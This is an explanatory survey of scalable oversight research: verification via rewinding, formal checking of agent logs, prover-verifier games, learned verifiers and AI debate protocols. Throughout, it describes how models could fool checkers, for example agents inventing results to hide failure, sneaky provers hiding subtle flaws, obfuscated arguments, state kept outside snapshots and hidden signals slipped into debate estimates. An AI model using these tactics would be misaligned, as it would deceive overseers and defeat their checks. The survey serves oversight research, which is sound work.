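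The contract does not fit Chen and colleagues' assumption well. If a contract is acceptable only when every clause is, a model can hide a single bad clause among 1,000 by falsifying one answer. The judge then faces the schedule problem again, and spot checks would take about 3,000 draws. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. That protects against one person's slip, but if five people judge each clause, the model has to falsify only 3 of the 5,000 answers, an even smaller share.

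### Rewinding the model

The judge in the complaints example needs the model to fix its labels before she picks her sample. Otherwise it could claim a false majority, look up each complaint as she asks about it and answer correctly every time. But receiving a million labels takes a lot of communication. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fix the labels with less communication, which relies on the judge controlling the machine that runs the model.

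The judge saves a snapshot of the model's state, asks how it labelled complaint 52, restores the snapshot, asks about complaint 907, and so on. Restoring the snapshot erases the earlier questions, so each answer depends only on the current question. The model has in effect committed to a complete list of labels without sending it. It also encodes the list and the working behind it in a longer string, designed so that different lists produce strings that differ in many places. The judge reads a few places in the string to check that the list gives the claimed majority, then compares a few labels with the oracle.

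For robust computations, Guan and colleagues prove that this protocol is sound even against a model with unlimited computing power. The protocol needs neither a second model nor unproven cryptographic assumptions. After a one-time setup, the judge's work depends on the length of the question and answer and on 1/ε, but barely on the length of the computation.

The experiment used images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that sees only six pixels of an image and names the right digit 59% of the time. The computation ran it on up to 67 million different sets of pixels from the same image and took a majority vote. At every size, the verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle calls and had less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the largest size, the verifier took an eighth as long as running the vote directly, while the prover took about 60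 times as long.

These votes were not close, since the number of calls implies that about 31% of the classifier's answers would have to change to alter the result. If changing 1% of them could alter it, reaching the same error rate would take about 2,800 calls, which is trivial for a classifier but a lot for a person. The oracle was a program with precomputed answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the protocol would work with human judges, who can give different answers to the same question on different days.

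Soundness also fails if the model can store anything outside the snapshot. An AI agent that can write to a file, a database or another agent could save a record of the earlier questions. A developer can prevent this by running the model in isolation on its own machines, but a customer who uses a model over the internet usually cannot restore its state or confirm that it kept nothing.

### An exact checker behind a fallible translator

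Some tasks can be checked exactly, as Lean checks mathematical proofs. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to AI agents that use tools such as booking sites. In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that if she flies, the hotel must start on the day she arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. A language model extracts the relevant facts from the agent's log and writes the user's conditions in Dafny, a programming language for specifying and proving what code does. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, then checks the conditions. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so the system rejects the trip.

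Zhou and colleagues compared this system with a language model that judged the log directly, and with one that could write and run its own checks in Python. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 did the judging in all three. The table averages their results over seven agents:

| Test | Model alone | Model with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Conditions on everyday tasks, such as food orders and travel | 66% | 70% | 75% |
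| Agents that invent results to hide a failure | 65% | 75% | 94% |

A judge with only 7 billion parameters detected over 90% of deception by agents ten times its size. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the system ignoring the agent's explanations and using only its actions and their results.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with a majority vote of three leading models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. No person checked the labels, so errors that the models share would count as correct. The mathematical guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. If the language model misreads the log or leaves out a condition, Z3 will produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, and Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors arose this way.

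### Questions with no list of checks

Most questions people ask an AI system have no formal statement. Suppose a minister asks a model to summarise a 900-page inquiry report and wants to know whether the summary is fair. Nobody can write a complete list of what fairness requires, so she can't pick a requirement at random to check. She can ask probing questions instead, and the model may answer five of them well.

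How much this should reassure her depends on how often a misleading summary would fail such a question. If it would fail half of them, as in Freivalds' test, it would pass all five only 3% of the time. If it would fail one in ten, it would pass all five 59% of the time. She doesn't know the actual failure rate, and no theorem can supply it. The rate can also change, because a model trained on the reactions of people like her can learn which questions they tend to ask. She also has no exact way to check the answers, so she may misjudge some.

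Researchers could plant errors in summaries and measure what share people catch. That would give an average for those errors and the models used, but the soundness theorem needs a limit that holds for anything the model might do. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about human mistakes. A success rate averaged over many people and tasks doesn't set a minimum for how well one person will check a model that is trying to make checking difficult.

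The minister can still certify part of the summary. If it contains 40 figures, her staff can compare every one with the inquiry report in an afternoon, and a program could make most of the comparisons. That would settle whether the figures are accurate, but a summary with accurate figures can still mislead by leaving out the most important chapter.

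## Training models to give answers a weak checker can check

The minister with the 900-page inquiry report had no test that every misleading summary would probably fail. Nobody knows how to write such a test for most questions, but a developer might be able to train a verifier to learn one while training the model to write explanations that pass it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced prover–verifier games, which are based on this idea.

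### Why the verifier has to move first

The game has two neural networks. The verifier reads a yes-or-no question and a message from the prover, and gives a probability that the answer is yes. Training rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the truth. Their losses, which training tries to make small, are

verifier: −log p(correct answer)  prover: −log p(yes)

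where p is the probability the verifier gives. The two share a goal when the true answer is yes and have opposite goals when it is no. Anil and colleagues want the game to end in a valid protocol, meaning one that is complete and sound.

The result depends on the order in which the two sides choose their strategies, and on whether the verifier sees the question before choosing. A strategy here is a whole rule for dealing with any question. Anil and colleagues compare eight arrangements, which reduce to four cases:

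| Who chooses a strategy first | Is a valid protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a valid protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, before seeing the question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, before seeing the question | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, both before seeing the question | No | No | The prover sends nothing useful |
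| Any order, if the verifier has already seen the question | No | No | The verifier adopts "always yes" or "always no" to suit that question |

The prover shouldn't go first, because it would then do best by sending messages that carry no information. Suppose the verifier has to estimate the probability that a model's answer is right, and 70% of the answers are. If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier's best estimate is always 70%, and the prover's average loss is −log₂ 0.7 = 0.51 bits. Now suppose the prover uses the explanations from the running example, which look convincing for 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The verifier's best estimate is then 86% for the 65 convincing answers in every 100 and 40% for the other 35, and the prover's loss rises to 0.60 bits. Any informative message raises the loss, because the verifier's estimates still average 70%, but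 with a logarithmic loss the low estimates add more than the high ones subtract.

A verifier that goes first, such as a judge who announces her rule in advance, can commit to saying yes only when it receives a valid proof. The prover then does best by supplying a proof whenever one exists, and no other rule would give the verifier fewer errors. If both choose at once, this good outcome is only one of several possible ones, as it was for the model that could prove all its right answers.

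The theorem assumes that the verifier can adopt a complete and sound rule. It also depends on the form of the game. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the match between equilibria and valid protocols no longer holds when some of the game's technical restrictions are relaxed.

Finding the verifier-first equilibrium directly takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation and then tested whether the verifier was robust. In one task, a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contained a single plus sign, and the verifier had to say whether the plus was a particular colour. The verifier could look at only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. The prover learned to point to the plus when the answer was yes, and to the most convincing patch it could find when the answer was no.

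They then froze the verifier and tried to fool it in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still recognised every true case, and it scored 1.0 and 0.99 on resisting false ones in the two tests. A verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover scored 0 on both tests because it had learned to accept any message.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

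Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea on language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They began with ordinary training, rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting grade-school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The decline was steepest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where a judge is most needed.

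Their remedy takes place in rounds:

1. The developer trains a small verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. The examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and half of them are wrong.
2. The developer trains a much larger prover, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns a reward for convincing the verifier of a right answer in the helpful role, and of a wrong answer in the sneaky role.
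3. Training stops once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions join the pool of examples, and the next round begins with both models reset to their starting weights.

The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for its batch. A solution 1.5 above the average earns 1.5 if it fits the role and loses 1.5 if it doesn't, while any solution below the average loses 1. Above the average, a helpful prover with a wrong answer therefore loses more the more convincing its solution is. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role ahead of being convincing. It worked less well, perhaps because the two roles drifted into different styles, which let the verifier recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics.

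In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that passed the checker, and its mistakes became subtler. When GPT-4 graded its solutions piece by piece, the worst piece still scored very low but the average rose, so the flaw was now a small part of an otherwise sound solution. In one case, the solution turned the problem's words into the wrong equation.

Although the contractors took no part in training either role, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and many more were right. The contractors also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

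Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with no roles, rewarding it only for the verifier's score, much as RLHF does. After each round, the verifier learned from the wrong solutions that had fooled it. This made the verifier somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors showed no significant improvement from round to round, again in a flawed pilot. Rewarding the model for being convincing when it was right and penalising it for being convincing when it was wrong seems to be what helped people. That requires an answer key, so the method only works for questions whose answers the developer already knows, unless the habit of writing checkable solutions spreads to other questions. They trained on only one kind of problem, so they couldn't test whether it does.

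### What legibility costs

Training a model to give answers that were easier to check made it less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that Kirchner and colleagues' model was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

Whether legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many errors the judge would otherwise miss. With the payoffs from earlier examples, a judge who accepts every answer from the 80% model earns 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.40 per answer. If she accepts all the right answers from the legible 60% model, she earns 0.60 when she catches every wrong one and 0.40 when she catches three quarters of them, so the legible model is worse for her if she catches fewer than three quarters. If she could already catch half of the 80% model's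 mistakes while accepting all its right answers, she would earn 0.60 from it, and even perfect checking of the legible model would gain her nothing.

Part of the tax may arise because the model had to use the same steps to find the answer and to justify it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to make its reasoning readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A translator must rewrite the solver's solution in checkable form without changing its answer, while a sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers. The sneaky version is given the right answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

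They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time:

| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince, as in Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

The tax nearly disappeared. The bottom row probably exaggerates the advantage, because Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the older method wrote its proof without reasoning first, which may explain some of its low score. The translations became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee ran no human study, so we don't know whether people can spot the 43% that defend a wrong answer. In training, the translator lost reward for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, which should help,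 but it has to recognise those answers without the answer key.

Splitting the work also means that the judge doesn't grade the solver's reasoning, so the solver has no incentive to leave out its doubts. The judge instead reads a justification written afterwards, which is not a problem if she can check it.

### Readable steps and the steps that mattered

A judge who reads the model's original reasoning to learn how it reached its answer may still not see which steps decided it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures the importance of each step by restarting the model from that point 50 times and checking how often it reaches the same final answer. In one geometry solution, two steps used almost the same words to say that the model might have made an error. One did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other led the model to a sign error in a point's position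 and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Other language models could not reliably identify such steps from the text. Even after training on examples, they did well only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked as most important in those solutions, 55–60% really were, which is about the most that measurement noise allows. In solutions that ended in a right answer, the figure was 8–16%, when about 72% was achievable. Obvious mistakes may be easier to notice than the step that makes a solution work. The solutions came from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but the pattern was similar for a larger one.

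Importance in this sense differs from logical necessity. If a model would compute a sum correctly every time it restarted, the step containing the sum has no importance by this measure, even though the argument fails without it. A judge who checks every step of a proof therefore doesn't need to know which ones mattered to the model. But a judge who has time to check only three steps out of a hundred is worse off, because the text gives her little help in finding the steps where the model could easily have gone another way.

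### What a learned verifier can guarantee

A developer can also write the verifier by hand and train only the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) study this approach in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Their verifier is a fixed algorithm proven to be sound against every prover, including one that knows exactly how it works. They trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer.

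Some answers come with a short certificate that a weak checker can verify. Suppose the model claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and supplies −1 and 3 as the certificate. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model claimed 3 instead, no integers would pass the second check, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

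A developer can safely reward a model for each answer that this verifier accepts, because no strategy reliably earns the reward with wrong answers. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment offered no such protection. The model may still fail to prove some of its answers, and Amit and colleagues measure how often it succeeds as an average over a given set of questions. If a model proves 90% of its answers to a verifier that accepts a wrong one at most 1% of the time, at least 89% of its answers are right. For the other 10% of questions, a user learns only that the model did not prove its answer.

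A learned verifier's guarantee against wrong answers is also an average. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of the wrong solutions in its tests. A prover with a copy of the verifier can write wrong solutions until one passes, which takes about 100 attempts, and submit only that one. This doesn't work against Freivalds' test, because the prover can't know the random numbers in advance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can serve as the checker in their protocol only if its chance of accepting a false claim has a limit that holds for every prover. They note that language models used as judges are known to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them, and a prover could exploit all of these biases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which pairs two language models with no further training, makes no claim of soundness because a verifier near the limit of its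 competence can miss a flawed argument.

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the gap partly to training that minimises average error. A verifier with an average error of 1% may be wrong 1% of the time on every question, or always wrong on one question in a hundred. The second kind is much more dangerous if a prover can influence which questions the verifier faces. In their version of the game, each side's loss depends on the verifier's worst case, and the verifier and prover can exchange several messages. They prove that the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the valid proof systems, provided that one exists for the problem.

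Hammond and Adam-Day also tested several protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Their protocol raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% compared with training it alone. To estimate the worst case, they ran each program ten times and counted the programs the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number, and a version with two provers that couldn't communicate reduced it most. However, a better training method made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, so a weak baseline may explain part of the 11%. The experiments also minimised average loss, whereas the theorem concerns worst-case loss, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the results as a guarantee of safety.

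Defenders of learned verifiers can reply that training against a sneaky prover searches for the worst case. Each round finds solutions that fool the verifier and trains it to reject them, so any that still fool it should be harder to find. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers, with three different rewards, against frozen verifiers from each of five rounds. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power (measured by pretraining compute), no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. Against verifiers a tenth of that size, two of the three attacks still succeeded until the fourth round.

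So fooling the verifier took more resources, sometimes more than Kirchner and colleagues gave the attackers. They acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover, even within one family of models. The added difficulty may be enough for a developer who checks a model that has never trained against the verifier. It is less reassuring for a developer who keeps training the model on the verifier's score, because that training is itself an attack with growing resources.

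The method also worked only when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover of similar ability can easily predict their mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues say that poorly chosen settings may explain both failures. If the lower limit is real, a verifier of fixed ability would eventually fall below it as models improve. Developers can build a larger verifier, but they can't make the people the method is meant to help more capable.

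This kind of training also produces a model that is skilled at deception. In Kirchner and colleagues' system, the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so whoever controls the prompt can ask for a convincing wrong solution. Hammond and Adam-Day worry that a model trained to mislead a weaker verifier could also learn to manipulate people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train critics.

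## Debate in theory: what an opponent lets the judge find out

In the earlier blood-pressure example, a reader who had never heard of control groups could not tell that the quotation left out the placebo result. A second AI system that is rewarded when she rejects the answer would have a reason to show her the next sentence of the paper. In a debate, two models argue before a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

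Economists studied this idea long before AI researchers did. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, if the parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A judge who knows the subject and what each party wants may not need competition, because she can assume that anything a party withholds counts against it. If she lacks that knowledge, competition is not enough in general. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge and scepticism.

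As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, full disclosure requires that some party wants the facts known, whatever they are. Suppose two firms sell rival drugs. Each will reveal the other drug's side effects, but neither will mention liver damage that both drugs cause. A debate about a single answer avoids this gap because one model gains if the judge accepts the answer and the other gains if she rejects it, so the truth helps one of them whether the answer is right or wrong.

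In the earlier example of 100 supplement answers, a reader who checks only that the quotations are genuine accepts 18 wrong answers and earns 0.34 per answer. Suppose an opponent shows her the undercutting passage for the 10 wrong answers that have one, and finds the larger contrary trials for 6 of the other 8. She then accepts only 2 wrong answers and earns 0.66 per answer, without learning how drug trials work. This assumes that the opponent can't also persuade her to reject right answers. It might do so by quoting a small trial in which the supplement had no effect, so the model defending the answer needs a chance to reply.

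### Rivals who can only talk

An ideal judge gains from a debate only if the messages tell her something about correctness that she didn't already have. In the notation used earlier, with M for the messages, the condition is

I(S; M | X) > 0

as Chen, Niu and colleagues show in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025). They describe each message as multiplying the judge's odds by the ratio between its probability if the answer is right and its probability if the answer is wrong.

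In the running example, an answer with a convincing explanation has an 86% chance of being right. Suppose an opponent now objects to every answer and convinces the judge for 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, regardless of how convincing the explanation was. A convincing objection lowers the 86% to 51%, and an unconvincing one raises it to 93%. If the judge accepts only answers with a convincing explanation and no convincing objection, her average score rises from 0.38 to 0.43. If objections convinced her equally often for right and wrong answers, they would not help her tell the two apart.

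Such a difference is not guaranteed when the debaters can only talk. Chen, Niu and colleagues model competitive debate as cheap talk and show that it always has a babbling equilibrium, so in the worst case an ideal judge does no better than without the debate. They add that this does not rule out other debates being informative.

A stronger conclusion follows if the messages are pure cheap talk, the debaters care only about winning, and the judge can only accept or reject. Right and wrong answers then have the same acceptance rate in every equilibrium. For any fixed way the judge responds to messages, let v be the highest acceptance rate that the model defending the answer can guarantee whatever its opponent writes. Each side can send the same messages whether the answer is right or wrong, so v is the same in both cases. By the minimax theorem, the opponent can also keep the acceptance rate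 from exceeding v. A debate can therefore help an ideal judge only if it contains something she can check, or if the debaters are not playing purely to win.

Some researchers would therefore drop the competition. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two advisers look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds. They prove that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with this method as with a debate, provided that the advisers' confidence roughly matches their accuracy. In a debate, the judge always has to choose between two answers, even if she can only guess. Suppose that collaborating advisers agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 15% of the time and still disagree the other 25%. A judge who can only guess is then right 72.5% of the time, against 50% in a debate. A judge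 who picks the right side more than 80% of the time would do better with the debate. The proof assumes that advisers follow instructions and want the truth, and Jiang and colleagues accept that their method is as vulnerable as debate to dishonest ones.

### What a limited judge can gain

If both models work only from the question, an ideal judge learns nothing from their debate, just as she would learn nothing from a single explanation. A judge with limited time can still learn a lot. In Go, the rules and the stones on the board already determine which player can force a win, but a novice can't work it out. If two expert programs play the game to the end, she only has to count the score.

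*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes supervising AI systems through debate. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Training rewards only the winner. In one example, a model recommends Alaska for a holiday and its opponent recommends Bali. The first model objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument without covering everything relevant to choosing a holiday. If both models choose their strongest points, its outcome is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

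Debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, and support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. They model the judge as H, any polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With a single argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with y, the judge can settle "is there an x that H accepts whatever y the opponent gives?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever" to the questions the judge can settle.

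Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, can be written as such a chain with a polynomial number of turns. The two models choose the values in the chain, and the judge, H, evaluates the result. This proves Irving and colleagues' Theorem 1, that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose a model claims seven. In each round it has to split its count between two halves of the range, and its opponent disputes one half:

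| Range in dispute | Model's claim | How the model splits it | True counts | Half the opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 0 and 0 | 9 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then that 9 = 3 × 3, so the model loses. If a total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so an opponent who knows the true counts can always choose a half with a false count until only one number remains. For a range of about a billion numbers, this takes 30 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

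A single prover can also convince a fast verifier of any claim in PSPACE, but the sum-check protocol used to do this can't take a person's opinion as its final check. A debate can end with a person's opinion because the judge only has to answer one ordinary question.

An opponent can't help the judge settle a question that depends on facts nobody can show her. Irving and colleagues note that two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. For a question about a long document, the models may show her short passages, but the passages must be genuine.

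### Cross-examination

Cross-examination saves the judge even more work. One model writes out a whole computation, its opponent points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Take the formula "(x or y) and (z or not y)", with x and y true and z false. The formula is then false, but the model claims that it is true:

| Step | What it computes | Correct value | Model's value | Does it follow from the model's other values? |
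|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | not y | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | z or step 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 4 | step 1 and step 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Step 4 is wrong too, but it follows correctly from the values the model gave for steps 1 and 3. The opponent should therefore point to step 3, and the judge needs only the values of z, step 2 and step 3 to see the error. If every step followed from its inputs, the final value would be correct, so a wrong final value means that at least one step does not follow from its inputs.

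Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. For a computation with s steps, each with two inputs, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million steps, the opponent identifies the disputed step in 20 bits, and the judge reads 3 more for its value and its two inputs, 23 in total. For a trillion steps, the judge would read 43 bits.

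In a debate, the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are provably the same as those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an extra string of advice that depends only on n. The judge therefore needs to read very little to settle any problem that debate can settle efficiently. She can't do much better, because she must read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on every bit of the input. Letting her choose at random what to read, with an error rate of up to a third, saves at most 3 bits.

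In the conference schedule from earlier, an opponent that knows about the conflict can point the organiser to Lee's two sessions, so that one check replaces 59 random ones.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They also count only the bits the judge reads, and a single bit can represent a hard judgment, such as whether a contract clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether such low counts are possible with weaker debaters, or with a judge whose reasoning the debaters can't inspect.

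### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

A real opponent may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified this weakness in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes how a debater on the wrong side can produce a long, complicated chain of argument that the honest debater can't rebut simply and concisely.

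A model might argue for a false conclusion in 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Neither debater can tell which one, and each step looks 99% likely to be true. If the honest opponent has to pick a step, it has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. It can tell the judge that the conclusion is wrong, but it could say the same if the conclusion were right. In the theory, an opponent with unlimited computing power always finds the false step.

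Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both debaters have limited computing power. The model being checked must follow an agreed procedure one step at a time, so its opponent can carry out each step itself and notice the first bad one. When a step calls for a human judgment on which people may differ, the model estimates how often people would say yes. A random number that neither debater controls then determines which answer is used. If the opponent disputes an estimate, the judge tests it by asking many people.

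The protocol assumes that small changes in people's answers have little effect on the result. If the probability that a person answers yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final result can change by at most Kδ, where K is a fixed number. For a procedure that draws one complaint at random and asks a person to label it, K is 1. For one that requires 100 separate approvals, K is up to 100. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants. The judge needs 192d² log 100 samples for the disputed step, where d is 150K. That is about 20 million human judgments if K is 1 and 200 billion if K is 100, however long the computation is. The designers chose these constants to make the proof work, and a practical version could probably use far fewer samples.

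The debaters must also be able to carry out the whole procedure. If a claim rests on 99 papers, each of which rests on 99 more, and so on for ten levels, the procedure has about 10²⁰ end points, too many for any model to work through.

Prover–estimator debate, which the same three researchers proposed in 2025, covers more of these branching arguments. One model breaks a claim into sub-claims, and its opponent estimates how likely each is to be true, so the opponent doesn't have to know which one is false. The protocol assumes the breakdown is stable, meaning small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it may fail on a particular one. The opponent has a winning strategy against any dishonest model, but that strategy can depend on what the model does.

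One way to make an argument stable is to support each sub-claim with several pieces of independent evidence and take a majority vote. But the judge may be unable to check that the evidence is independent. For example, ten studies might each look sound but all use the same faulty patient records. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, argues that a dishonest model could exploit this in a way that no check by the judge would reveal. The construction's designers acknowledge that the judge can't verify independence by consulting people. The post's author doesn't work on debate and published it partly because no expert had checked it.

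### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a protocol that covers the same class of problems as prover–estimator debate and gives a guarantee for every question. The model breaks its claim into sub-claims and marks each as true or false. Its opponent can either win the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, or pick one sub-claim at random for the model to defend in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim.

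In their example, a model claims that most of the papers on a subject support a statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and the model marks 66 as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 marks are false. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has at least about a 26% chance of finding a false one. If the model marks only 50 papers, one false mark is enough to make the claim false, and the chance can be as low as 2%.

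Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. The opponent gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ that is at least zero, and ρ is the smallest possible total:

ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, subject to Σ_{i in B} tᵢ ≥ 1 for every set B of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion

The opponent picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, correcting all the model's false marks would reverse it, so those marks form one of the sets B. Their weights add up to at least 1, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, each weight is 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers, ρ is 50, and for a claim that needs all of its 100 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100.

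If a debate has d levels and the rules limit sensitivity to ρ, one run catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With a limit of 4 and three levels, where each claim splits into 99 sub-claims at each level, that probability is at least 1 in 64. Running the debate 191 times raises it to at least 95% and takes one human judgment per run, while judging every end point would take 970,299 judgments. An honest model that can answer all its sub-claims and keep the sensitivity low always wins.

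Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If each step in the breakdown has a sensitivity of at least 4, the three levels need at least 58 human judgments to keep errors to 5%. This count includes judgments the opponent consults while searching for the flaw. The proof assumes that the final questions all differ and that the judge and debaters can learn people's judgments only by asking for them, as all the earlier theory does.

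The opponent in this protocol has to understand the argument's structure well enough to calculate the weights, but it doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false. A judge with the same understanding could therefore do the opponent's job with a table of random numbers. Because the opponent doesn't need to find the error, obfuscation is harmless, but the protocol also loses the main advantage of cross-examination, in which the opponent uses its knowledge to lead the judge straight to the error.

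| Protocol | What the debaters must be able to do | What the problem must be like | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | Find any error, with unlimited computing power | Solvable with moderate memory | Every question |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Carry out the whole procedure | Small changes in human answers barely affect the result | Every question |
| Prover–estimator debate | Break up claims and estimate how likely each part is | The breakdown is stable | The average over many questions |
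| Li and colleagues' protocol | Answer every sub-claim; calculate the weights | Every step has low sensitivity | Every question |

A contract that fails if any one clause is bad has high sensitivity, so the last two protocols can't efficiently settle whether it is sound. Doubly-efficient debate can settle this, but it needs a very large number of human judgments whenever the debaters dispute a clause.

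### What else the winning argument conveys

A debate can end in the right verdict and still give the judge a misleading impression of something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a model that must show a bridge is unsafe. Several sound arguments would be enough to show this, and the model can choose the ones that hint at neglected maintenance, which nobody has asked the judge to consider.

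They prove that this can happen in doubly-efficient debate. The judge upholds an objection only if an estimate is wrong by at least 1/(4d), so the model can use smaller errors to signal a hidden fact, raising every estimate slightly for one value and lowering every estimate slightly for the other. If each shift is below 1/(16d), the model's chance of winning against an honest opponent stays within 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the procedure itself outputs yes.

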